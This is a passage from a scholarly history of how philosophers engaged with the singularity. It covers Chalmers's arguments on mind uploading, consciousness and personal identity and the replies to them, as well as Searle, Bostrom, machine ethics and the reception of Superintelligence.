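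Shanahan's article also combines the two traditions. His main philosophical sources are Wittgenstein and Buddhist thought, but he rewrote much of the article after discussing it with Bostrom and Yudkowsky at a conference in Oxford in January 2011.

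## Uploading, consciousness and personal identity

Chalmers's advice on values and virtual worlds is about living safely alongside superintelligent machines, while the last part of his article is about joining them, the option he had chosen at the Summit. He thought isolation from AI++ would cut people off from progress elsewhere, and that life as inferiors might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster. In the long run, joining them probably means giving up the biological brain. Chalmers wrote that the key question for anyone thinking of uploading is "will I survive?" He divided it into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

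Philosophers had argued about both questions long before the Singularity Institute invited Chalmers to New York. He could rely on his own work from the 1990s and on Parfit's discussion of teletransportation, neither of which depends on an intelligence explosion. When he republished this part as a book chapter, *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), he needed only small changes to remove the word "singularity". His 2010 question about survival in "a post-singularity world" became a question about survival in "an advanced future world".

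### Ways to upload a person

Chalmers sorted the methods by what happens to the brain and by where the information comes from:

- **Destructive uploading** destroys the original brain. Technicians might freeze it, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model.
- **Gradual uploading** replaces the brain bit by bit. In the method that people discuss most, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place and moves on to the next.
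- **Nondestructive uploading** leaves the brain intact. It would probably require a scanner like today's brain imagers but fine enough to record single connections between neurons, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.
- **Reconstructive uploading** rebuilds a person from records, such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and other people's memories.

These categories overlap. Gradual uploading normally destroys the original brain, but slowly, and a computer could run any stored scan immediately or centuries later. The choice is remote for most people, but Chalmers pointed out that anyone with enough money can already arrange to have their brain frozen after death. Their views on uploading should affect the instructions they leave.

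### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers holds that consciousness is a further fact about a system, in the sense that complete knowledge of its physical structure would not reveal what it experiences. He illustrated this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows all about the physical processes of colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red. This is a claim about knowledge, and Chalmers noted that most philosophers who believe that everything is physical accept it too.

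Whether an upload could be conscious depends on a dispute between biological and functionalist theories of consciousness. According to biological theories, only living tissue can be conscious, whereas functionalists think anything with the right causal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He conceded that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but nobody knows how neurons could be either, so he thought the default should be to allow that both can be. However, each of us knows from our own case that a brain can be conscious, and nobody has comparable knowledge about silicon. The default therefore needs support, which Chalmers supplied with the gradual-replacement argument.

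Suppose that robots replace a woman's neurons one at a time, and each replacement does exactly what its neuron did. The signals in her head stay the same, so she behaves as she would have without the replacements. If she said at the start that she was conscious, the computer at the end says so too. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded out, or stayed.

If she lost consciousness suddenly, replacing one component would have taken her from full consciousness to none. But the robots could have replaced that component in ten smaller steps, and then either her consciousness would fade over several of them or one of them would end it. Dividing the steps further leads either to fading or to a single neuron, or part of one, whose replacement ends her consciousness. Chalmers found the second outcome extremely unlikely.

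Fading is harder to rule out. Halfway through, the woman might see only in black and white, yet still pick out the red apples, describe the sunset as red, and apparently believe what she said. She would be badly wrong about her own experience although nothing had changed in how her mind worked. Chalmers considered this implausible, so he concluded that her consciousness would remain and that a full upload would be conscious.

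At this point the argument relies on a judgement of plausibility. The woman's testimony can't help, because she would say the same things whether or not her experience had faded. People can also be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients with brain damage, for example, are blind and insist that they can see. A defender of Chalmers can answer that those patients have a fault in how their brains work, while the woman has none. But a biological theorist thinks that losing living tissue is itself a fault, even if it never affects behaviour. The argument shows that the biological view has a strange consequence, which is a good reason to doubt the view but doesn't refute it.

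Chalmers also predicted that people would stop doubting that uploads are conscious once their friends and relatives had partly uploaded and were behaving normally. He is probably right, but this would not show that uploads are conscious, because an unconscious friend who behaved normally would be just as convincing.

A further argument, which Chalmers calls "dancing qualia", is meant to show that an upload would have the same experiences as the original. He imagines a switch that alternates between part of a person's brain and a silicon duplicate of it. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience of colour might flip between red and blue with each press, yet the person would never notice. Chalmers concluded that consciousness is an organisational invariant, a property shared by any two systems with the same causal organisation. Being a computer is such a property, since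 a simulated computer is a computer, but wetness is not, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

### What the replacement parts have to do

The argument assumes that a functional isomorph of the brain is possible, meaning a system whose parts interact in the same causal pattern as the brain's. Chalmers acknowledged this assumption. If some neurons behave in ways that no computer can calculate, no upload can be an exact isomorph, and the argument does not apply to uploads.

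Susan Greenfield thought neurons would be very hard to replace because they constantly adapt to new situations. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that a simulation could include the chemistry that makes neurons adapt, which would add work but no new kind of obstacle. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that an approximate copy would do, as with any emulation, if it differed from the original by no more than the brain's ordinary background noise.

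That standard is sensible for a working upload, but it is looser than the one in the gradual-replacement argument, where each part "perfectly" emulates the part it replaces. The looser standard is probably good enough. If random noise in a neuron doesn't extinguish consciousness, errors of the same size in its replacement shouldn't either, unless they build up.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a more basic doubt in "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism", a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He argued that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire partly to protect themselves from the by-products of their own metabolism, which silicon chips do not have. If much of the brain works like this, the only perfect replacement for a neuron might be something very like a neuron, and the argument would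 not extend to computers.

Chalmers could reply that a chip only has to send the right signals at the right times, and that a computer can calculate how metabolism would have affected those signals. This reply works if signalling between neurons is all that matters for consciousness. Seth doubts that it is, so the disagreement is again about whether function can be separated from living material.

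### Dennett, Kurzweil and Brown on consciousness

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, described the article as "a mystery story of sorts". He was puzzled by how Chalmers could argue so well that function is enough for consciousness and still insist that consciousness is a further fact. According to Awret, Dennett thought that Chalmers's work on gradual replacement showed the further-fact view to be unfounded. If an upload that works like a brain must be conscious, consciousness seems to involve no further fact beyond function.

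Chalmers replied that the argument shows only that if a brain is conscious, its functional duplicate is too. Someone who thinks physical knowledge leaves nothing unexplained about brains can say the same about computers, and someone who finds a gap for brains will find an equal one for computers. He summed this up as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out". He also noted that he had called fading consciousness strange, not logically impossible.

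Chalmers has the stronger case in this exchange, because an argument that two things are alike can't show what either of them is. The argument doesn't support the further-fact view either, and it doesn't answer Dennett's older objections to that view. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers holds the view, including faith and fame. Chalmers replied that very many people share it, including Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, to whom Dennett's explanations could hardly apply.

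In the same reply, Chalmers apologised for not citing Dennett's "Where Am I?" (1978), which he said had significantly influenced his discussion of uploading. In the story, Dennett's brain controls his body by radio and a computer duplicates the brain's work. Chalmers's question of whether a reconstructed Einstein would be Einstein came from a 1981 dialogue by Hofstadter. The article therefore draws on older and more academic sources on this subject than its reference list suggests.

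Kurzweil agreed with Chalmers on nearly everything about consciousness. According to Chalmers's description of his commentary, Kurzweil thought that believing anyone else is conscious takes a "leap of faith", and that machines that seem conscious almost certainly will be conscious. He dismissed zombies as scientifically irrelevant because nobody could observe the difference. Chalmers welcomed the agreement as a sign that his own combination of views was "not entirely idiosyncratic". The agreement is slight evidence, since it shows that someone else can hold these views together but not that they are true.

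Richard Brown attacked the principle of organisational invariance. He considered a biological materialist, who thinks that consciousness is a physical process in living brains. On that view, a perfect computer simulation of a person would not be conscious. Brown argued that if the simulation included a whole world with physics like ours, the simulated person would be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious person but without consciousness. A materialist could therefore accept that zombies are possible, and Chalmers could no longer use them to show that materialism is false.

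Chalmers answered that a simulated brain is not a physical duplicate of a brain, because a brain consists of neurons and the simulation consists of processes in silicon. The simulated brain looks to the simulation's inhabitants as our brains look to us, but that doesn't make it a physical duplicate, just as a liquid that looked and behaved like water but had a different chemistry would not be water. What Brown described is only a functional duplicate, and biological materialists have always accepted that those could lack consciousness. This answers Brown's use of zombies but does not show that the biological materialist is wrong about the simulated person. For that, Chalmers still needs the argument from gradual replacement.

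### Two arguments about identity

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. If someone killed Chalmers but spared his exact twin, Chalmers would be dead. So personal identity, unlike consciousness, is not an organisational invariant, and an upload could be only a digital twin.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On psychological theories, a person survives through a continuing chain of memories and other mental states. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers had no settled view but was more sympathetic to psychological theories than to biological ones. He set out an argument on each side, using a man called Dave as his example.

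| | For pessimism | For optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A scanner uploads Dave and leaves his brain intact | Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months |
| First claim | The upload, DigiDave, is not Dave | The system after 100 months is Dave |
| Second claim | If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the brain is destroyed | If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading |
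| Conclusion | Dave dies in destructive uploading | Dave survives instant destructive uploading |
| Best reply | Dave survives as two people | The stages in between are what carry Dave across |

The argument for pessimism starts with a case in which Dave's brain is scanned without being destroyed. There are then two conscious beings, DigiDave in the computer and BioDave in the old body. It seems obvious that BioDave owns Dave's house and is married to Dave's wife, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave. If so, DigiDave is a copy. Destroying Dave's brain wouldn't change anything about DigiDave, so it is hard to see how that could turn the copy into Dave.

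A closest-continuer theorist can say that DigiDave becomes Dave once BioDave is gone, because DigiDave is then the closest continuer. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to someone else. One could also insist that DigiDave was Dave all along, but BioDave has at least as good a claim. If both are Dave, they are the same person, which is hard to believe when they now have different thoughts and are in different places.

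Chalmers thought the optimist's best reply was to treat the case as fission. Parfit discussed a person whose brain hemispheres are each put into a new body, where both work well. Neither new person can be identical to the original, since then both would be, but Parfit thought the original stands to each in the relation that matters in survival. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. A drawback of this reply is that if Dave survived equally as both, it is no longer clear why BioDave should keep the house.

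The argument for optimism relies on small steps. Let $\text{Dave}_n$ be the system after $n$ months. If replacing 1% of a brain never changes who someone is, then

$$\text{Dave} = \text{Dave}_1 = \text{Dave}_2 = \cdots = \text{Dave}_{100},$$

and the man with no neurons left is Dave. To resist, someone has to hold that a particular replacement ended Dave's life. Making the steps smaller then leads to the conclusion that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us all the time.

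Arguments from small steps are risky, since removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does. A pessimist could say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave has half survived after 50 months and is gone after 100. Chalmers accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think that Dave slowly dies rather than lives throughout. He also asked whether we would likewise die slowly as our bodies replace their matter over the years.

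Chalmers then argued that if Dave can survive 100 months of replacement, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive a process that takes hours, with every neuron still replaced separately while he is awake. His stream of consciousness would continue from each moment to the next, and so from beginning to end. Chalmers took an unbroken stream to be an extremely strong reason to say that a person has survived. He then shortened the process to minutes, then seconds, and finally an instant.

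The last part of this argument, which moves from gradual to instantaneous uploading, is the weakest. If an upload takes ten hours, the brain loses about three neurons in every million each tenth of a second. If it takes ten seconds, the brain loses 1% of its neurons in the same interval. If it is instantaneous, no partly replaced brain ever exists, and only a recording connects the neurons to the silicon. Chalmers thought the pessimist's best reply was that these intermediate systems pass a person's identity along. People similarly say that the ship of Theseus remains the same ship as its owners replace every plank over the years, whereas a replica built from scratch is a new one. He doubted how far the comparison extends to people, because the question about the ship, unlike the question about survival, seems to be about words.

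### Where Chalmers ended up

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments fails, but Chalmers could not say which. He instinctively leaned towards optimism, but wrote that he would hesitate before a destructive upload. He was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and said he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

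This advice holds on either of the two general views of survival that Chalmers took seriously. On a further-fact view, someone could know all the physical and mental facts about Dave and DigiDave and still not know whether Dave had survived. On a deflationary view, there is nothing more to know once we know that the two have certain psychological and causal connections and lack certain biological ones. Chalmers called the deeper kind of survival that people imagine "Edenic survival", as if we had it in the Garden of Eden and still believed in it after the Fall.

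Chalmers thought that if the further-fact view is right, gradual uploading very probably preserves the person, while destructive and reconstructive uploading might or might not. If the deflationary view is right, he thought, gradual uploading is nearly as good as ordinary survival and the other kinds are reasonably close, partly because ordinary survival, such as waking up in the morning, is itself less than the "Edenic" survival we supposed it to be.

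Chalmers was committed to further facts about consciousness but not about survival, because he thought people are certain that they are conscious, whereas nobody is certain of having survived in the Edenic sense. Awret summarised him as concluding that a further-fact view of identity is probably unjustified. This slightly overstates the article, in which Chalmers wrote that he was unsure. He did not say that he leaned towards the deflationary side until 2012.

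Reconstruction from records raises a special problem. If Chalmers and his twin had identical brain scans, uploads made from the two scans would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how the choice of file could decide which of them wakes up. A defender of reconstruction can reply that the upload's causal link to one brain decides this. Chalmers mentioned this reply without much enthusiasm.

### Corabi and Schneider, Dainton and Blackmore on survival

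Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading. One reason was that a person could go from Australia to the United States by destructive upload without passing through the places in between, and objects don't behave like that. Chalmers answered that some do. Yale moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century, and such a move might take effect the moment somebody issues a decree. A database also remains the same database when a technician copies it to another city and erases the original.

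The examples show that there is no general rule against jumps, but it is less clear whether people are like universities in the relevant way. Chalmers argued that a materialist can't treat people as special here, since on that view they are no more fundamental than universities. But trees aren't fundamental either, and a decree can't move a tree to New Haven. A university's location, by contrast, depends largely on what people agree about it. If a person is an organism, as biological theorists believe, the tree is the better comparison.

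Corabi and Schneider thought that gradual uploading also involves a jump, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the duplicate comes into being. Chalmers replied that there is no such moment, because a working system exists throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and it moves one neuron at a time, if it moves at all. Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual uploading preserves the stream of consciousness, someone could duplicate the stream by uploading one person to two places. Chalmers found it hard to see how a brain could work as a single system with two separate sets of replacements. If it could, and the sets were later separated, the result would be another case of fission, which was already a puzzle before anyone thought of uploading.

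Barry Dainton agreed with Chalmers that continuity of consciousness is central to survival, and went further in concluding that people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading, because only the gradual kind lets the stream of consciousness continue. Dreamless sleep poses a difficulty because it interrupts the stream. Dainton answers that someone who falls asleep and wakes up is the same person if the stream *would* have been unbroken had they stayed conscious all night.

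Chalmers was not convinced that this closes the gap. Even if one person would have existed throughout an uninterrupted night, the interruption might still have produced a second person. He admitted that Dainton had thought about the matter more than he had.

Dainton also pointed out a tension in the article. If an unbroken stream of consciousness settles whether someone has survived, there seems to be no room for a further fact about survival, and so nothing for a deflationary view to reject. Chalmers had found it plausible in 2010 that no question remains once the stream is known to continue. In 2012 he allowed that one might, since it is not obviously inconceivable that different selves could swap places within a single stream. He now treated continuity as the best guide to survival but not an infallible one, which makes his case for gradual uploading slightly weaker than it looked in the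 article.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore held an extreme form of the deflationary view in her commentary "She Won't Be Me", whose title refers to her own future self. On this view, nobody survives even from one moment to the next, so uploading can't take survival away from us. According to Awret, she found this exhilarating and liberating.

Chalmers moved closer to her view. In the article he had said that psychological, causal and biological connections each give us some reason to care about our successors. By 2012 he was inclined to think that anyone who gives up Edenic survival loses the special reason to care about their own future, because those connections had seemed important only as signs of Edenic survival. He added that he found this concern impossible to abandon, whether or not there are reasons for it. If people came to feel the same concern for their uploads, uploading would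 be on a par with staying alive.

### Pigliucci's reply and the wider profession

Massimo Pigliucci, who had mocked the CUNY talk in 2009, answered Chalmers in the book that reprinted this part of the article. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, treated consciousness as a biological process and compared it to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate in any amount of detail without producing sugar. He regarded destructive uploading as suicide that leaves a copy behind.

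The comparison explains the biological view well but gives little reason to believe it. Sugar and wetness are plainly not organisational invariants, but remembering a telephone number is one, since a computer that simulates the process ends up with the number. The gradual-replacement argument is at least an attempt to show which of these consciousness resembles. Pigliucci's objection on identity is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. The philosopher John Danaher observed in an article for the think tank IEET that two beings can both be conscious without having any important connection, and that people hope to preserve their own stream of experience.

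The PhilPapers survey of 2009 asked 931 professional philosophers about a closely related case. A machine scans a person, destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Chalmers gave the results by theory of identity:

| View of personal identity | Share holding it | Survival | Death |
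|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

A philosopher's theory strongly affects their answer but doesn't determine it. About a fifth of those with a psychological view still thought the machine kills people.

Uploading is a more drastic change than teletransportation because the duplicate has no neurons, so some philosophers who are optimistic about teletransportation should be pessimistic about uploading. In 2020 the survey's organisers, Chalmers and David Bourget, asked about uploading. Roughly 54% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and 28% the view that it is survival. Opinion on teletransportation had also shifted, with about 40% now choosing death and 35% survival, though the survey covered a different and larger group. About 39% thought that some future AI systems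 would be conscious, compared with about 3% for the systems of the time. Chalmers's instinct in favour of destructive uploading is therefore a minority view among philosophers, but his belief in conscious machines has considerable support.

Philosophers have also continued to draw on Chalmers's work on uploading. The PhilArchive entry for his 2014 book chapter on the subject lists citations in papers on cryonics, digital avatars and whether personal identity can be transmitted. It also lists Clas Weber's "Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading", published in 2025 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article on the singularity in 2010.

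## Philosophers who came to the subject by other routes

Chalmers wrote about the intelligence explosion only after an invitation. A few other philosophers helped found the movement that later invited him. Some wrote about the subject because an editor sent them a book, and others because a charity paid them to spend several months on it.

### Hofstadter's symposia

Chalmers's doctoral supervisor, Douglas Hofstadter, featured Kurzweil in a university symposium nine years before the New York Summit. In 1997 Hofstadter had organised a series of public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* described him as a vocal critic of several major AI projects. He then organised the two symposia on superintelligent machines that Chalmers mentions, at Indiana University in 1999 and at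 Stanford on 1 April 2000.

In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the full announcement of the Stanford event, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement shows that Hofstadter was drawing on books by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, each of which predicted that computers would surpass people within the century. According to the announcement, the scenarios were "surrealistic" and often shocking, but the two writers were not crackpots and reviewers had taken them seriously.

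The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panellists were the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, who invented genetic programming. None of them worked in philosophy, although Stanford's philosophy department was one of the seven sponsors. All seven were listed as Stanford bodies, so the event did not depend on a singularitarian organisation.

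Among the speakers, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach the human level soon, while Holland and Koza did not. Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had disappointed people for decades because the theory wasn't good enough. Merkle and Moravec opposed Joy's proposal that people give up the most dangerous technologies altogether. Kelly thought machines would take over many specialised jobs without replacing humanity. Nobody on the stage argued that intelligence requires a living brain, the objection philosophers would have been most likely to raise.

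The event reached many of the same people as the later Summits. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist, advertised it to the Extropians, and Jones (2000) replied in *Re* that he might drive up from the Mojave Desert to attend. The Foresight Institute's announcement of the webcast, *Controversial Spiritual Robots debate now online*, called the debate the best on machine intelligence that academia had seen in years.

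In 2006 the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit and held the first one at Stanford, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* lists Hofstadter, who had invited Kurzweil to discuss the subject six years earlier, among the speakers. Hofstadter did not become a convert, and in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said he preferred a world in which computers are "still very very stupid".

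Hofstadter's doubts reached philosophers through his former student Chalmers, who cites a 2005 article by Hofstadter for its scepticism about predicting AI from hardware trends and about forecasts measured in decades. Chalmers shared the doubt about hardware trends.

### Searle and the other reviewers of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book also attracted philosophers who thought he was wrong, some of whom debated him before it came out. In the autumn of 1998, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, moderated a discussion of the book at Telecosm, a conference held by the technology writer George Gilder at Lake Tahoe. Dembski (2021) recalled in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that the discussion led him to write a critical article for the religious magazine *First Things*. An abridged version appeared in an anthology of Kurzweil's critics.

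John Searle was at the same conference. Bill Joy recalled in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that he was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over, and that Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel they had just shared. Searle had therefore encountered Kurzweil's ideas at an event run by a technology enthusiast before he reviewed Kurzweil's book for *The New York Review of Books* in April 1999.

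Searle granted for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but replied that this had no bearing on whether they would think or be conscious. He argued that Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it. Nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, and Searle thought a simulation of a brain was no more likely to be conscious.

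Searle used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. It examined 200 million positions a second and gave each final position a score, which its programmers said depended on about 8,000 factors. Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess. He argued that a man who knows nothing about the game could win by following a good enough rule book, so winning doesn't show that a computer understands chess.

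Searle also saw the puzzle about identity. If he made a million copies of himself, he asked, which of them would vote, and who would own his house? Searle meant this as ridicule, but Chalmers later began an argument by asking who would keep Dave's house after an upload.

Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation or a duplicate, and that an artificial stomach could digest a pizza. He added that the man in the room is only one component, like a single neuron, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" could mean two things. His pocket calculator, he said, is equivalent to him in answering sums, but not in having the conscious thoughts that go with working them out.

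Searle is right about the ambiguity, and Kurzweil's letter does not remove it. But although Searle accepted that hardware with a different chemistry could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as the brain, he did not say which powers those are. Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument is meant to show that the powers that matter are the ones a functional copy would share. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, attributed the disagreement to a chasm between traditional philosophy of mind and the newer sciences of mind, but this overlooks the philosophers on his own side.

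The review barely covers the intelligence explosion. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that unconscious machines will design better machines until people lose control of them.

Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in a magazine for general readers, drawing his argument from his own work on the Chinese room. Colin McGinn, another philosopher of mind, also reviewed the book, in *Hello, HAL* for the *New York Times* (McGinn 1999), and thought it the best of the three he discussed. Both men came to the subject because a popular author had written about their speciality, and neither made it a research topic.

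### Bostrom and the philosophers inside the movement

Nick Bostrom, who was already active in the transhumanist movement, made the subject a research topic. He took part in the Extropians' discussions in the 1990s, and in 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. That year he also published his paper on the arrival of superintelligence, while working on a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics.

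Max More, who started the Extropian movement, was another trained philosopher among the founders. He wrote a doctoral thesis on personal identity at the University of Southern California. Both men are listed as speakers at the first Summit, three years before Chalmers's talk, but the Singularity Institute had not yet hosted a philosopher whose reputation came entirely from mainstream work.

These careers make it harder to say whether believers brought philosophers to the subject, because the two groups overlapped. Bostrom belonged to both. He got the idea from the same books and mailing lists as the singularitarians, and he helped to shape what they believed. He later invited others, as when his Future of Humanity Institute helped to host Chalmers in Oxford in 2010.

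The institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a wealthy writer on information technology. It gave Bostrom a post where he could study superintelligence without first persuading a philosophy department that it was a respectable speciality. Later funding came partly from donors who were worried about AI.

Bostrom was also a successful philosopher by ordinary standards. In 2003 *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a leading general journal, published his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Jesse Prinz and Barry Dainton used ideas of this kind in the 2012 symposium. But the simulation argument is about probability and what observers should infer from their own existence, subjects that philosophers already recognised. His work on superintelligence appeared mostly in specialist journals and collections until he published a book about it in 2014.

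### Machine ethics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen came to intelligent machines from ethics and the study of minds. Allen, a philosopher, had worked on animal cognition, and in 2000 he published an article with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser on how to build an artificial moral agent. Wallach worked at Yale's bioethics centre. Their book *Moral Machines* came out shortly before Chalmers's talk.

They were concerned with systems that people were already building or soon would, such as software that makes financial or medical decisions without supervision. They distinguished operational morality, where designers anticipate every situation and decide in advance what the machine should do, from functional morality, where the machine itself assesses the moral features of a situation. A machine can need functional morality long before it is as intelligent as a person.

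Designers could aim for functional morality from the top down, by programming a moral theory, or from the bottom up, by training a machine on examples. A machine that follows a utilitarian theory would have to calculate the effects of its actions indefinitely far into the future, while one that learns from examples might learn the wrong lesson. Wallach and Allen favoured combining the two approaches. Chalmers drew a similar contrast between programming an AI's values and producing them by training, but he applied it to machines that could outwit anyone who tried to correct them.

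Machine ethics therefore had its own origin and would have existed without the idea of a singularity, but the two were not entirely separate. Wallach spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007, two years before Chalmers, and the book discusses the Singularity Institute's plans for friendly AI. The institute seems to have been looking for ethicists as well as philosophers of mind.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

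Four academics edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that contains the longer version of the Bringsjords' essay on faith. Amnon Eden was a computer scientist at Essex, and the other three belonged to philosophy departments: James Moor at Dartmouth, Johnny Søraker at Twente and Eric Steinhart at William Paterson University in New Jersey. On the face of it, their involvement is the best evidence that philosophers were organising work on the singularity without Chalmers.

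The book appears to have grown out of a conference. In October 2010, Eden ran a session on the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich, where researchers from the Singularity Institute presented several papers. The call for essays for the book, then titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, followed soon afterwards, with abstracts due by 15 January 2011.

In the call, the editors complained that much of what people hear about the singularity comes from fiction, popular depictions and "apocalyptic propaganda", so they asked for scholarly essays that would test the idea. They named Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking as people who had taken machine intelligence seriously, but did not mention Chalmers.

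Chalmers could have influenced them, since his draft had been online for months by then. Steinhart certainly knew it by 2012, when he contributed to the symposium. But the dates are just as consistent with two groups noticing the same gap independently. Establishing a direct link would require a letter, an acknowledgement or an editor's recollection, so it is safest to say that the article may have encouraged the book without prompting it.

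Steinhart's career makes it more plausible that his interest arose independently. He had studied computer science and worked as a programmer before becoming a philosopher, and he wrote about digital survival well before Chalmers did. In 2008 he published an article on transhumanism and the theologian Teilhard de Chardin in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had a different name when Bostrom helped to start it. Steinhart's interest came partly from the transhumanists and partly from computing and religion, and it predated the 2012 symposium.

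The book, like the symposium, included both open submissions and invited contributions. Eden, Moor and colleagues say in *About the Volume* that they invited computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, biologists and economists to contribute, and that reviewers assessed the essays. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute contributed a chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote the opening overview with three of the editors (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012).

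*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) has a whole part for the sceptics, with chapters including Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Most essays in the book also came with a short reply by someone else. This exposed disagreements better than the symposium did, where nearly all the replies came from Chalmers.

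Readers who liked *Singularity Hypotheses* were impressed mainly that such a book existed. On the book's website, Marcus Hutter wrote that the singularity had "finally" become acceptable socially, philosophically and scientifically. The computer scientist Terry Winograd found the arguments less interesting than how many serious people cared about them. David Wood, who had reported on Chalmers's talk, thought that a new field of singularity studies was about to emerge, though he noticed contributors talking past one another. The philosophers Marcin Miłkowski, David Koepsell and Patrick Lin also praised the book. These comments are poor evidence of what the profession thought, because the editors chose them.

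Akop Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* for *Minds and Machines*, a journal on philosophy and computing that Moor had once edited. Philosophers had helped start the new field that Wood expected, but it was moving away from them. The May 2013 call for a second volume was especially for economic, historical, political and psychological approaches, and did not mention philosophy.

### Searle and Floridi on *Superintelligence*

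Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, was a bestseller and reached far more people than either collection. It gave philosophers who would not have answered a call for papers on the singularity a book by a colleague to respond to.

Searle reviewed it for the *New York Review of Books* that October, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He repeated the argument he had used against Kurzweil and drew a new conclusion from it. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives except those their users attribute to them, so we have no reason to fear that a superintelligent machine will want to kill us.

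Searle's objection here is weaker than his 1999 one. By his account, Deep Blue had no desire to win, but it still found the moves that beat Kasparov. Likewise, Chalmers's machine that values scientific progress would be no less dangerous if it didn't literally want anything. Bostrom's argument requires only that the machine reliably steers events towards some outcome. Searle had conceded in 1999 that machines might do everything Kurzweil predicted, which undermines most of his later reassurance.

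Floridi objected on different grounds. In a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", he divided the debate into two churches, the singularitarians and the "AItheists", who hold that machines can never truly think. He rejected both. He wrote that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible, because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. He thought speculation about superintelligence distracted comfortable people from real problems, including the harm people do to each other with existing technology.

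Floridi's point about distraction doesn't depend on a forecast, and it has held up better than his other points. His claim about engineering has held up poorly if "true AI" means a machine that performs most intellectual tasks well. He can answer that today's systems act successfully without being intelligent, but this returns him to Searle's position, which is open to the reply that successful action is enough to make a machine dangerous.

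Floridi wrote this while working at Oxford, where Bostrom also worked. He had been writing about the philosophy of information and the ethics of artificial agents since before the Summits began, and Chalmers had cited him on machine ethics. Although he was criticizing Bostrom and Bostrom's readers, he already had his own views and audience.

### Paid to work on AI safety

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, paid about a dozen philosophers to spend several months in the city working on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped fund the fellowship.

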